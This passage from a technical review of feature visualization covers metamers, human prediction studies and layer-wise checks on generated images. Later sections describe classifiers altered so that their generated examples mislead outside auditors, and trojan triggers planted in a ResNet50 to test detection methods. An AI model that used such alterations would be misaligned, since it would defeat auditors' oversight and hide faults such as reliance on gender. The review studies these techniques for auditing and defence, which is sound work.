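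This also suggests testing an image on a dozen other classifiers, which is easier than recruiting participants. The test can give the wrong answer, though. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that groups of robust vision transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other models recognized poorly.

### Reconstructing images from logits

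Robust models might give better images because their gradients guide the search better, or because they retain more information about the input. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities by reconstructing images without the classifier's gradients. They trained an image generator to turn a classifier's 1,000 logits back into the original 64 × 64 photograph, with random numbers to fill in details the logits don't determine. They did this for a robust ResNet-152, a standard ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3.

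Even the standard classifiers' logits preserved many details, including colours, textures and backgrounds. The reconstructions often had the wrong number of objects, put them in the wrong places, or swapped left and right. Classifiers are often trained on mirrored photographs, which may explain the left-right errors.

Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the robust network's version closer to the original 76.5% of the time. An automatic measure of visual difference was also lower for the robust network, at 0.31 compared with 0.38 for the standard one. Between the two standard networks, people preferred ResNet 52.7% of the time. The robust network's reconstructions also varied less when the random numbers changed, which suggests that its logits determined more of the picture.

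Better gradients therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the test measures how much information this generator could extract, and a standard network might keep the same information in a form that is harder to decode. Even when the classifier had labeled the original photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time for the robust network and 49% for the standard one.

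Reconstruction can also help explain mistakes. When the robust network misclassified a photograph, the reconstruction was still faithful and showed no sign of the wrong class. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of these images were good but its boundaries between classes were in the wrong places.

### Newer vision models

The gap between standard and robust models persists in newer designs. Lukas and colleagues confirmed that late-layer metamers from single networks, including a standard vision transformer, remain unrecognizable. They got clearer images by matching several convolutional networks at once, switching to the next network every ten steps. An image that matches all of them can't depend as much on the quirks of any one. But it shows what the networks have in common and hides what is peculiar to each, which an explanation often needs to show.

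In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. One of their methods trains the new encoder to give an altered photograph nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The two encoders should therefore produce largely similar embeddings for ordinary photographs.

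Starting from noisy grey, a plain search for an image with the same embedding as a photograph produced noise with the original CLIP. With the robust version, it recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and even small details such as text, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. Changing the starting point mostly moved objects or flipped the picture. Searching for images that matched a written prompt also produced noise with the original CLIP, but recognizable paintings and public figures with the robust one. Two models can therefore behave similarly on photographs but respond very differently to other images.

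These tests cover only image encoders. A complete vision-language model passes an encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer. Fort and Whitaker cite adversarial images from 2024 that fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, so complete systems of that generation had a related weakness, but the images don't show what inverting a current system would produce.

### What a tidy image can hide

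Fort and Whitaker generated images of volcanoes and skylines from standard CLIP models, the same kind of model from which Croce and colleagues got noise. They point out that natural images and noise-like patterns can both match the same embedding, and that their layered method steers the search toward the natural images. CLIP does respond to the volcano image, but someone who saw only that image would not know that static can produce the same response.

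Patterns similar to the static can override what is visible in a real photograph. Croce and colleagues tested how often models' choices match people's when judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. One standard CLIP model's choices matched 85% of the time, but this fell to 0% after adversarial changes of at most 1.6% of the brightness range per pixel. The robust version's choices matched 91% of the time on unaltered pictures and 72% after the changes.

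Regularizing the search can't fix this, because it changes the picture but not the model. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet, people recognized its metamers more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained version. Anyone who saw only the smoothed images would overestimate how closely the network's responses match human perception. Inverting a robust model instead doesn't solve the problem either, because the images then explain the robust model and not the standard one that people may be using.

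It is therefore worth reporting the activations the search reaches on the same model with and without the regularizer. If static produced without the regularizer activates the target as strongly as the image produced with it, that image shows only part of what the target responds to.

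## Whether generated examples help people predict a model

Someone who looks at a generated image usually forms a guess about the unit, such as "this unit detects fur". The guess is useful only if it helps them predict how the unit will respond to images they haven't seen. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people examples for a unit and then asking for predictions. Generated images help, but in direct comparisons they have never clearly helped more than ordinary dataset examples.

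### Choosing between two photographs

Most later studies build on a task from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each trial in the standard version has three steps:

1. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it as little as possible. These reference images are either all generated or all dataset examples.
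2. Two new photographs appear between them. One activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, rates their confidence, and learns the right answer.

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The units were channels of GoogLeNet, and the generated images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, including its reward for diversity.

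In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers. The researchers picked 36 of these channels at random and nine because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images, 92% with dataset images, and close to 50% without reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset images than with generated ones.

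Borowski and colleagues included the dataset images as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to do best. The dataset images kept their advantage in most layers and for the nine hand-picked channels. People did only slightly better on the hand-picked channels than on the randomly chosen ones, which is some evidence that published examples aren't unusually easy, although nine channels is a small sample.

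A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, ten of them experts. The experts did no better than the others. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the first experiment online with nine of its channels:

| Participants | Reference images | Correct with generated images | Correct with dataset images |
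|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| 23 experts and lay people | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people | One strongest | 64% | 73% |
| 260 crowd workers | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 65% | 84% |

The extra reference images helped much more when they were photographs than when they were generated. This is probably because nine photographs differ in most respects, so whatever they share is easy to notice. Some participants found the generated images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful study.

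### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Choosing between two photographs doesn't test whether inversion separates causes from correlates, which is the main argument for it. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues found a gravel feature whose top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road. Someone who wrongly concludes that the feature detects lizards will still choose a photograph of a lizard on gravel over one of a bus.

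In their main 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, recognizing the type of scene wasn't enough to choose correctly.

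The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet channels, with 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Dataset images, a mixture of both kinds, or dataset images blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People scored above 50% without any reference images because some coverings are obviously more damaging than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. With the examples, people scored about seven points higher than without them and about four points higher than this rule. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

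The results don't support the claim that generated images are better at showing causes. But the dataset images also lost the large lead they had in the first task, as we would expect if part of that lead came from matching correlates such as the lizard. However, the second task was also harder. For most channels, people did little better than chance whatever they saw, which left less room for any difference to appear.

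The test could also have missed a small advantage, because the margins of error were three to five points. Each square covered about 16% of the picture, which is too large to distinguish, for example, a unit that responds to an eye from one that responds to the fur around it.

### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether newer networks were easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units, so fewer concepts would have to share each one. The researchers ran the two-photograph task on nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, including two versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. About 30 people judged each of 767 units.

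With dataset images, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every network, and no network did better than GoogLeNet. Generated images were less helpful than dataset images for all nine networks. Generated images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 led to significantly better predictions than those from the standard version, which fits the earlier evidence that such robust models produce clearer images. Even so, dataset images for the robust network were far more helpful than its generated images.

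The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the query photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of using the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply with dataset images as examples and fell almost to chance with generated ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others do, so people who can recognize a unit's most extreme inputs may understand little about its ordinary strong responses.

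### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task using DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each query photograph q, their method computes

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

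where s(q, E⁺) is the photograph's average similarity to the strongly activating reference images, and s(q, E⁻) is its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the correct query and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

The constant α comes from fitting the scores to a small share of the human results. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

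Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, and noise in the human results limited the best possible figure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick, from the untested units in each of two networks, the 42 it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest. 236 people then found the first group much easier than the second. For generated images, the researchers report a correlation of 0.95, but this compares averages for whole networks, not individual units.

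They then scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks using dataset images. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (r = −0.54). When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a unit is important or sophisticated. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour.

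The score also doesn't show whether a reader has confused a cause with a correlate, since a lizard on gravel looks like other lizards on gravel whether the model responds to the lizard or the gravel. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate automated scores for explanations of text features.

### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing. They could infer from the weakly activating images what the unit did not respond to, and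 reject the query that resembled them.

This matters most for comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored higher on the ResNet-50 (83%) than on the transformer (80%), but their gain over the new baselines was larger on the transformer (about 27 points) than on the ResNet-50 (about 23). But elimination can't fully explain why dataset images helped people more than generated ones. Dataset images still led by nine points in the 2020 experiment that showed people a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

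Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tests. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers tested SAE features from six vision transformers and analyzed responses from 377 people. On the clicking test, where 50 is chance, the score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of about the same size. Features that were active in a small area were generally easier to understand.

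People were often poor judges of their own understanding. Of the six models, participants were on average most confident in the descriptions for DINOv2, but they scored lowest on its clicking test. For each feature, they saw a MACO image along with nine dataset images and maps of where the feature was active in them, so the study can't show how much the generated image contributed.

### Whether better generators would change the result

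One objection to the early studies is that they tested only one way of generating images, the method from *Feature Visualization* or a version tuned for other networks. Fel and colleagues repeated the causal test on three networks with MACO, and people made better predictions with its images than with those from the older method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the older method gave no significant improvement over showing nothing, and that adding transparency to the MACO images made no significant difference. VITAL's user study also found that a newer generator improved people's predictions for units inside a network.

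These retests show that early results underestimated how much generated images can help. They don't show that the new images are better than dataset examples, because Fel and colleagues didn't include dataset examples and the VITAL figures compare only generators. The disadvantage of generated images in the two-photograph task held up with more people and more networks, but those tests used only the older kind of generator. Testing MACO, VITAL and dataset images on the same units would largely settle whether the newer images help people more than dataset examples do.

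### Single units, directions and classes

Another objection is that most of these studies tested single units, many of which respond to several unrelated things and so can't be made simple by any set of examples. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions found by a method related to sparse autoencoders. In three experiments with 481 people, the directions were consistently easier to understand, especially in deeper layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also favours directions over neurons in AlexNet.

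However, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic improvement over the original layer when they applied their automated score to two types of sparse autoencoder. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different methods to find directions, and Colin and colleagues chose one direction for each neuron from the photographs that activated it most.

Better targets could make generated images more useful, but they should make dataset examples more useful too. The experiments by Colin and colleagues used only photographs, so they can't show which kind of example would improve more. The diagonal strokes for one SAE feature in Stable Diffusion show that a generated image can sometimes reveal something that is hard to see in photographs, but that was a selected case.

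Class images raise a different problem. People already know what a dumbbell looks like, so they could identify the photograph with the higher dumbbell score without seeing any examples. A more useful test would measure whether the generated image helps them predict something surprising, such as a high score for a bare arm. The early studies didn't test this, so they don't show whether class images help people find unexpected cues.

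### Natural photographs as test questions

The two-photograph task favors dataset examples because the reference images and the correct answer are both strongly activating images from the same dataset. If grass usually appears behind the animals that activate a unit, participants can often answer correctly by matching the grass.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a model behaves on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict responses to more photographs of the same kind, because a correlate is useful as long as it keeps appearing with the cause. The reply is weaker if the goal is to predict what happens when the two no longer appear together, for example when a classifier trained on photographs of dumbbells in people's hands is given one of a dumbbell on a rack.

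The covered photographs came closer to testing this, and the two kinds of example did equally well. The objection therefore casts doubt on how large the dataset images' lead is, but it doesn't show that generated images are better. A stricter test would use natural photographs in which the possible causes appear separately, such as a lizard on a leaf and gravel with no lizard. Someone who thinks the gravel feature detects lizards would then choose the wrong photograph.

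### Showing examples and testing a guess

For most units, dataset examples are the best place to start. It helps to show about nine of them alongside some weakly activating images, with maps of where the unit is active. Examples from the middle of the unit's range also help, since people predict poorly when they have seen only extremes.

Generated images, clearly labelled as generated, are a useful second source alongside photographs because the two tend to mislead in different ways. If the photographs suggest "lizard" and the generated image suggests "gravel", people have two specific guesses to test. In the 2021 experiment, however, a mixture of the two did not lead to higher accuracy than either alone.

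Before seeing any more activations, the reader should write down a guess specific enough to be wrong. "Responds to gravel, with or without an animal" is better than "outdoor textures". The reader should then collect pairs of new photographs on which the competing guesses disagree, predict which photograph in each pair will activate the unit more, and only then run the model. Some pairs should differ only moderately in activation. Someone who guesses at random on 20 pairs will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

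A second person should make the same predictions without seeing the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Generated examples help only if people who see them predict the model better than people who don't, however convincing the examples look. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw generated images were right 67% of the time, seven percentage points more often than people who saw none.

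## Checking that a generated example reflects how the model treats real inputs

A generated image of a cat and a photograph of a cat can both get a high cat score from a classifier while activating quite different intermediate units. The generated image would then show one way to raise the score, but not how photographs raise it. This could partly explain why people usually predict a unit's responses less accurately from generated images than from photographs.

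In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check whether a model processes a generated image as it does real ones. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features, such as paws, and should therefore activate some of the same units. A good generated image of a cat should activate those units too.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

They ran the check on GoogLeNet, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. The targets were units in the last layer, because each of those units stands for a known class, whereas nobody knows for certain what a unit in an earlier layer should respond to. The check works as follows:

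1. Pick ten classes at random and generate ten images for each.
2. Collect photographs of the same classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for pairs of images. The pairs consist of two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, or a generated image and a photograph of its class.
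5. Put the result for the generated images on a scale set by the two kinds of photograph pairs.

The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest and ignores their exact sizes. If s stands for the average correlation, the score for a layer is

score = (s_generated − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.15 between a generated cat and a cat photograph. The score is (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the generated cat is no more similar to real cats than an airplane is, and a score of 1 means it is as similar to real cats as they are to one another.

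Geirhos and colleagues used a sample of pairs, because comparing photographs of all 1,000 classes in each of GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. The similarity score stayed near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the end is expected, because the search directly raises the class score, which the last layers feed into.

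Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do badly on this check, using two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the network's classes, on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and NINCO has only objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. They concluded that a simple shift away from the training data doesn't explain the generated images' low scores, but those images may be much further from that data than either collection is. The test also compared unusual photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares generated images with ordinary photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the original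 check.

### What a low score means

A model's early layers can process two images differently even when both show the same concept. For example, a pencil drawing and a photograph of a cat differ in colour and texture, which are the kinds of features early layers mainly respond to. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a generated image may differ from photographs in these low-level features. They object that the score is also low in many middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects.

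The check is also sensitive to layout. One early layer has 64 channels, each with a value at every position on a 112 × 112 grid, for a total of 802,816 activations. The correlation compares these values position by position, so moving a cat to another corner changes the result. Photographs also differ in layout, so in early layers even two photographs of the same class have a low correlation, which can be close to that of two photographs from different classes. If two cats have a correlation of 0.12 and a cat and an airplane have 0.10, a difference of 0.01 moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the same-class and different-class correlations were less than 0.01 apart. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

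A high score can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit in that network might respond only to the grass, but a generated image of a realistic cow on grass would still pass the check, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. An arm holding a dumbbell could pass for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient.

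Whether a generated image needs to activate the network's layers as real photographs do depends on the image's purpose. If a classifier gives a bare arm a high dumbbell score, an image of a bare arm is very informative, even though it would probably activate many layers differently from photographs of dumbbells. A low similarity score is a good reason not to claim that an image shows how the network processes typical photographs, but it doesn't justify ignoring an image that reveals a mistake.

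### How newer methods do

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the target's activation and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty lets the search exaggerate whatever in the photograph activates the target, but discourages it from changing everything else.

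Ordinary generated images again did badly. The accentuated images scored above the ceiling, meaning they were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The paper calls them "super-natural", but an image can score above the ceiling simply by leaving out what is peculiar to individual photographs. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part that all cats share and an equally large part peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50, while an image with only the shared part has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

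Some of this success is built in, since the method starts from a photograph and penalizes moving away from the photograph's activations. But staying close to the photograph isn't enough, as a very large penalty weight λ gave excellent scores in the early layers and worse ones in the later layers. A moderate λ worked best overall.

Accentuated images can still mislead. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and targeted the "school bus" logit, it changed the picture substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. To address this, the paper shows changes only in areas that an attribution map identifies as having activated the target in the original photograph. In a test using photographs that activated a feature for atypical reasons, people predicted correctly 58% of the time with accentuated images, 56% with dataset examples and 50%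 with neither. The two-point lead over dataset examples is small compared with the standard errors of about five points.

To evaluate MACO, Fel and colleagues used a related measure: the distance, in the network's intermediate layers, between generated images and the nearest real photographs of the class. On three networks, this distance was between 19% and 40% smaller for MACO than for the older Fourier method. Without lower and upper reference values, these figures can't show whether MACO's images are close to real photographs or only closer than the older method's.

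VITAL should do well on the check in the layers it uses, because it matches the activations of real photographs there. A fair test would use other layers and photographs outside its reference set. VITAL might score lower on that test, because its matching doesn't account for the positions of the activations.

Generated images can resemble real photographs in a late layer of the model without being understandable. Görgün and colleagues compared methods by their images' activations in the layer just before ResNet50's classification layer. In a map of these activations for five dog breeds, the photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier images all landed at a single point away from every photograph, while the DeepInversion and VITAL images landed in the right clusters. Yet it was hard to recognize a dog in the DeepInversion images. Over all classes, DeepInversion's images were closer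 to real photographs in this layer than VITAL's, with an FID of 36 compared with 59, but CLIP recognized them less than half as often.

### What the highest point leaves open

An image that passes the check still shows how the unit responds to only one input. Activation maximization finds an input that activates a unit most, and the reverse search finds one that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the unit, knowing both extremes guarantees almost nothing about its activation on other inputs.

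Consider two units with a single input x, which could be the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Suppose units f and g respond to the brightness x of a pixel. Both responses keep rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so searching for the inputs that produce the highest and lowest responses gives the same results for both units. But at x = 0.5, f is 0.001 and g is 0.999, because f responds strongly only to a very bright pixel, while g responds strongly to almost any pixel that isn't black.

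Anyone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units, so at x = 0.5 they will be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them. Someone who ignores the extremes and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

The theorem generalizes this example. If a unit's activation ranges from f_min to f_max, always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

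Suppose a rule predicts a unit's activations from its extremes, meaning its lowest and highest activations, f_min and f_max, and the inputs that produce them. For any such rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the difference between f_max and f_min. The proof uses two piecewise linear functions along the line from the lowest-activation input to the highest. One stays at f_min until the halfway point and then rises to f_max, while the other reaches f_max by the halfway point and stays there. At that point their values are f_min and f_max, so any single prediction is off by at least half the difference for one of them. The extremes don't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new input's activation is closer to f_max or f_min.

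Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What we know about the unit | Whether the extremes guarantee useful predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downward) | No, although the unavoidable error may shrink to a quarter of the range |
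| Its slope has a known limit | Only if the limit is low enough |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

A limit on the slope has to be strict. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and its slope can never exceed 1, it must be a straight line. A limit of 2 already allows both functions in the proof.

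The failure for linear units is surprising, because the best image for a linear unit was earlier a copy of its weights. Here each pixel has a limited range instead of the whole image having a fixed length. Take two units with two pixels each, both ranging from 0 to 1:

0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when only the first pixel is bright, and their minimum of 0 when only the second is. When both pixels are bright, one unit's activation is 0.99 and the other's is 0.01. The search pushes each pixel to its limit however small its weight is, so the image shows only the signs of the weights. If the image's length were fixed instead, the extremes would determine the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a regularizer could restore the guarantee in this way. This works only if we already know the unit is linear, and units deep in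 a network are not.

### Whether the theorem matters for trained networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every input and every unit of a given kind. Generated images may still be useful for the units that training produces, or for the inputs people care about. In experiments, people who saw generated images predicted units' responses better than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that there is no contradiction. For every unit that an observer predicts correctly, there could be another with the same extremes that the observer would get wrong, and they know of no way to tell in advance which one the observer is examining. But training may be unlikely to produce such misleading units. A person who sees fur in a generated image will expect other pictures of fur to activate the unit to some degree. That expectation may be right for most units in a network trained on photographs,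 but the theorem doesn't take it into account. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, and point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so it would be rash to assume that training never produces anything like them.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested a prediction suggested by the theory, that people should find simpler units easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units that people had already judged, they ran the search from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the beginning of the search (r = −0.36). The relationship was weaker when the measure covered the whole search, and another measure, of how straight the search's path was, showed no relationship (r = 0.02). They call this very preliminary evidence.

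The theorem assumes that the viewer sees only the extremes of a unit's range, whereas several newer methods add knowledge of real data. VITAL matches the activations of photographs, and Zhou and colleagues sample inputs at different levels of activation, which shows the viewer more of the unit's range. This can narrow down what the unit does, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for every input. Geirhos and colleagues say that their result extends to dataset examples, since two units can share the same ten top photographs and differ on everything else. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to generated images, although photographs pass the layer check by definition.

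### What this means for outside auditors

Geirhos and colleagues also altered trained classifiers so that the images generated from them had nothing to do with how the classifiers respond to real images, while accuracy barely changed. This matters most for people who examine a network that somebody else trained, such as regulators. Researchers had proposed inversion for such audits, but a company could have a reason to interfere with it. For example, the company might prefer to hide that its classifier relies on people's gender if correcting this would make the classifier less accurate.

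Changing the search settings isn't enough to protect an auditor from a model altered to make its generated examples misleading. One such alteration still worked when the search started from a photograph, and another still worked when the search made no random changes to the image. Both also worked on an adversarially trained network. Dataset examples aren't a safe replacement, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

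Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone will alter a network this way in practice, and most developers don't want to deceive anyone. They expect a known alteration to be easy to detect, but think people could then invent new ones, as has happened with adversarial examples. An auditor can still use generated images to get ideas about what to test, but should draw conclusions from the network's responses to real inputs the auditor has chosen, because these alterations barely change those responses.

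### A checklist

The same approach makes sense when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend generated images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Someone who has formed a guess from a generated image can check it in these ways:

1. Generate images from several random seeds, and show all of them. Görgün and colleagues used three seeds per class, while Geirhos and colleagues made ten images per class for their check. It also helps to decide when to stop the search before seeing any results. Geirhos and colleagues say that there is no principled rule for this, and for one of their own illustrations they chose the stopping points that looked best.

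2. Test real inputs that contain the suspected feature and real inputs that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. A simple measure is the proportion of pairs in which the input with the feature gets the higher activation. A result near 50% means that the guess has no predictive value. This is the most important test, because it is the only one of the four that directly tests the guess.

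3. Run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, to see what the prior and the search settings produce by themselves. The idea comes from a test that Adebayo and colleagues developed in 2018 for attribution maps, some of which look sensible even though they have little to do with the model's decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a version that replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, beginning with the last. In its own results, randomizing the classification layer was enough to change the maps a great deal.

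4. Measure similarity layer by layer, with both the floor and the ceiling. The photographs should be ones that the method didn't use to make the image. For a unit inside the network, the photographs that activate it most can take the place of a class. The scores for individual layers are more useful than an average, because a high score at the end can hide a low one in the middle.

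## Using generated examples to find faults and test scientific models

Researchers have used generated examples to look for hidden faults in classifiers, to see what a cancer classifier has learned, and to predict what excites neurons in an animal's brain. These uses are most informative when researchers can check the conclusion against something other than the generated image, such as a fault they planted or a recording from a real neuron.

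### Triggers planted in a classifier

A trojan is a fault somebody plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it gives an answer the planter chose. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a trojan unless the test images happen to contain the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used trojans to test inversion because the researchers already knew the triggers.

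Researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50. Four were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji. Four were visual styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, applied to the whole photograph. The other four were ordinary objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For example, the network was meant to label a photograph containing a fork as "cicada".

To plant a patch or a style, they altered one training photograph in 3,000 and changed its label. For an object, they changed only the labels, on about one photograph in 1,500 that already contained it. Accuracy on ordinary photographs then fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles changed the network's answer 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43% of the time.

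Casper and colleagues ran nine methods on the class that each trigger leads to and kept the ten best images from each. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. The table averages the results by type of trigger:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
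|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier images of hidden units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier images of the class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR, an existing trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| CPPN images of hidden units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN images of the class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE (patches cut from real images) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
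| Patch from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Patch from an image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier method, the standard one from *Feature Visualization*, did no better than guessing. The CPPN method raises the same class logit, but it uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, and the search changes that network's weights. This change alone tripled the success rate, so the class logit was a usable target and the Fourier images did not show the information it contained.

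The patch methods instead search for a patch that makes the classifier give the target label when pasted into photographs of other things. This suits the task of finding faults, because an image that simply maximizes "cicada" may show a cicada, which reveals no fault.

The results are erratic, though. The two generator methods are closely related, yet 98% of people identified the fork from one method's images and only 1% from the other's. No method worked for styles. People who saw all the images chose the right style only 8% of the time, below the guessing rate, so the images must have misled them.

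The generated images had a clear advantage over attribution. Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods photographs that already contained the patch triggers and checked whether the resulting maps highlighted the patch. Only one method, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

They didn't test the more obvious alternative, showing people real photographs that the classifier gets wrong. This might have worked for objects. If one photograph in 1,500 contains a fork, a standard set of 50,000 test photographs has about 33 with forks, and the trojan would make the classifier label about ten of those "cicada". Somebody looking through the photographs labelled "cicada" could well notice the forks. Generated images add the most for the planted smiley patch, because no clean photograph contains it. The best single method reached 62% on that patch.

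The test was also easier than a real audit. Every search targeted the right class, whereas an auditor would have 1,000 classes to examine and no list of eight options.

### The 2024 competition

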